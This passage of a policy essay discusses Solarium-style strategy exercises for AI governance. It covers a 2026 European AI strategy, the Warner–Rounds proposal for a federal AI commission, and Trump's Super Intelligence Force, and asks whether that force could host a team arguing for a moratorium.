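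A group of independent experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) between May and September 2026. An editorial lead settled disagreements about content, and industry experts could comment but had no veto. The strategy covers economic strength, public institutions and protection from AI-enabled shocks. It leaves out military AI, which a Solarium exercise would almost certainly have to cover.

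In March 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds proposed an AI commission, which Warner compared to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by Congress in 2019 and named after Eisenhower's exercise. Rundle (2026), in *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*, reports that more than three quarters of the cyber commission's 82 recommendations were in place or under way by 2024, although the Trump administration later reversed some. Warner spoke of "almost existential questions". But FedScoop describes what appears to be the same bill as dealing with jobs, training and competitiveness, and the bill's text (U.S. Congress) limits the commission to economic changes caused by AI.

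Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), its leaders are the heads of national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and federal personnel. They are to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, religious organisations and others, but the force has no budget or legal authority of its own.

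Eisenhower did not need a new law for Solarium either, so Trump could ask the force to organise a similar exercise. But the force's stated purpose would be an obstacle for a team that argued for a moratorium. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as wanting to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. The team would have to persuade him to reconsider that aim, while all three of Eisenhower's teams could take their aim as given.
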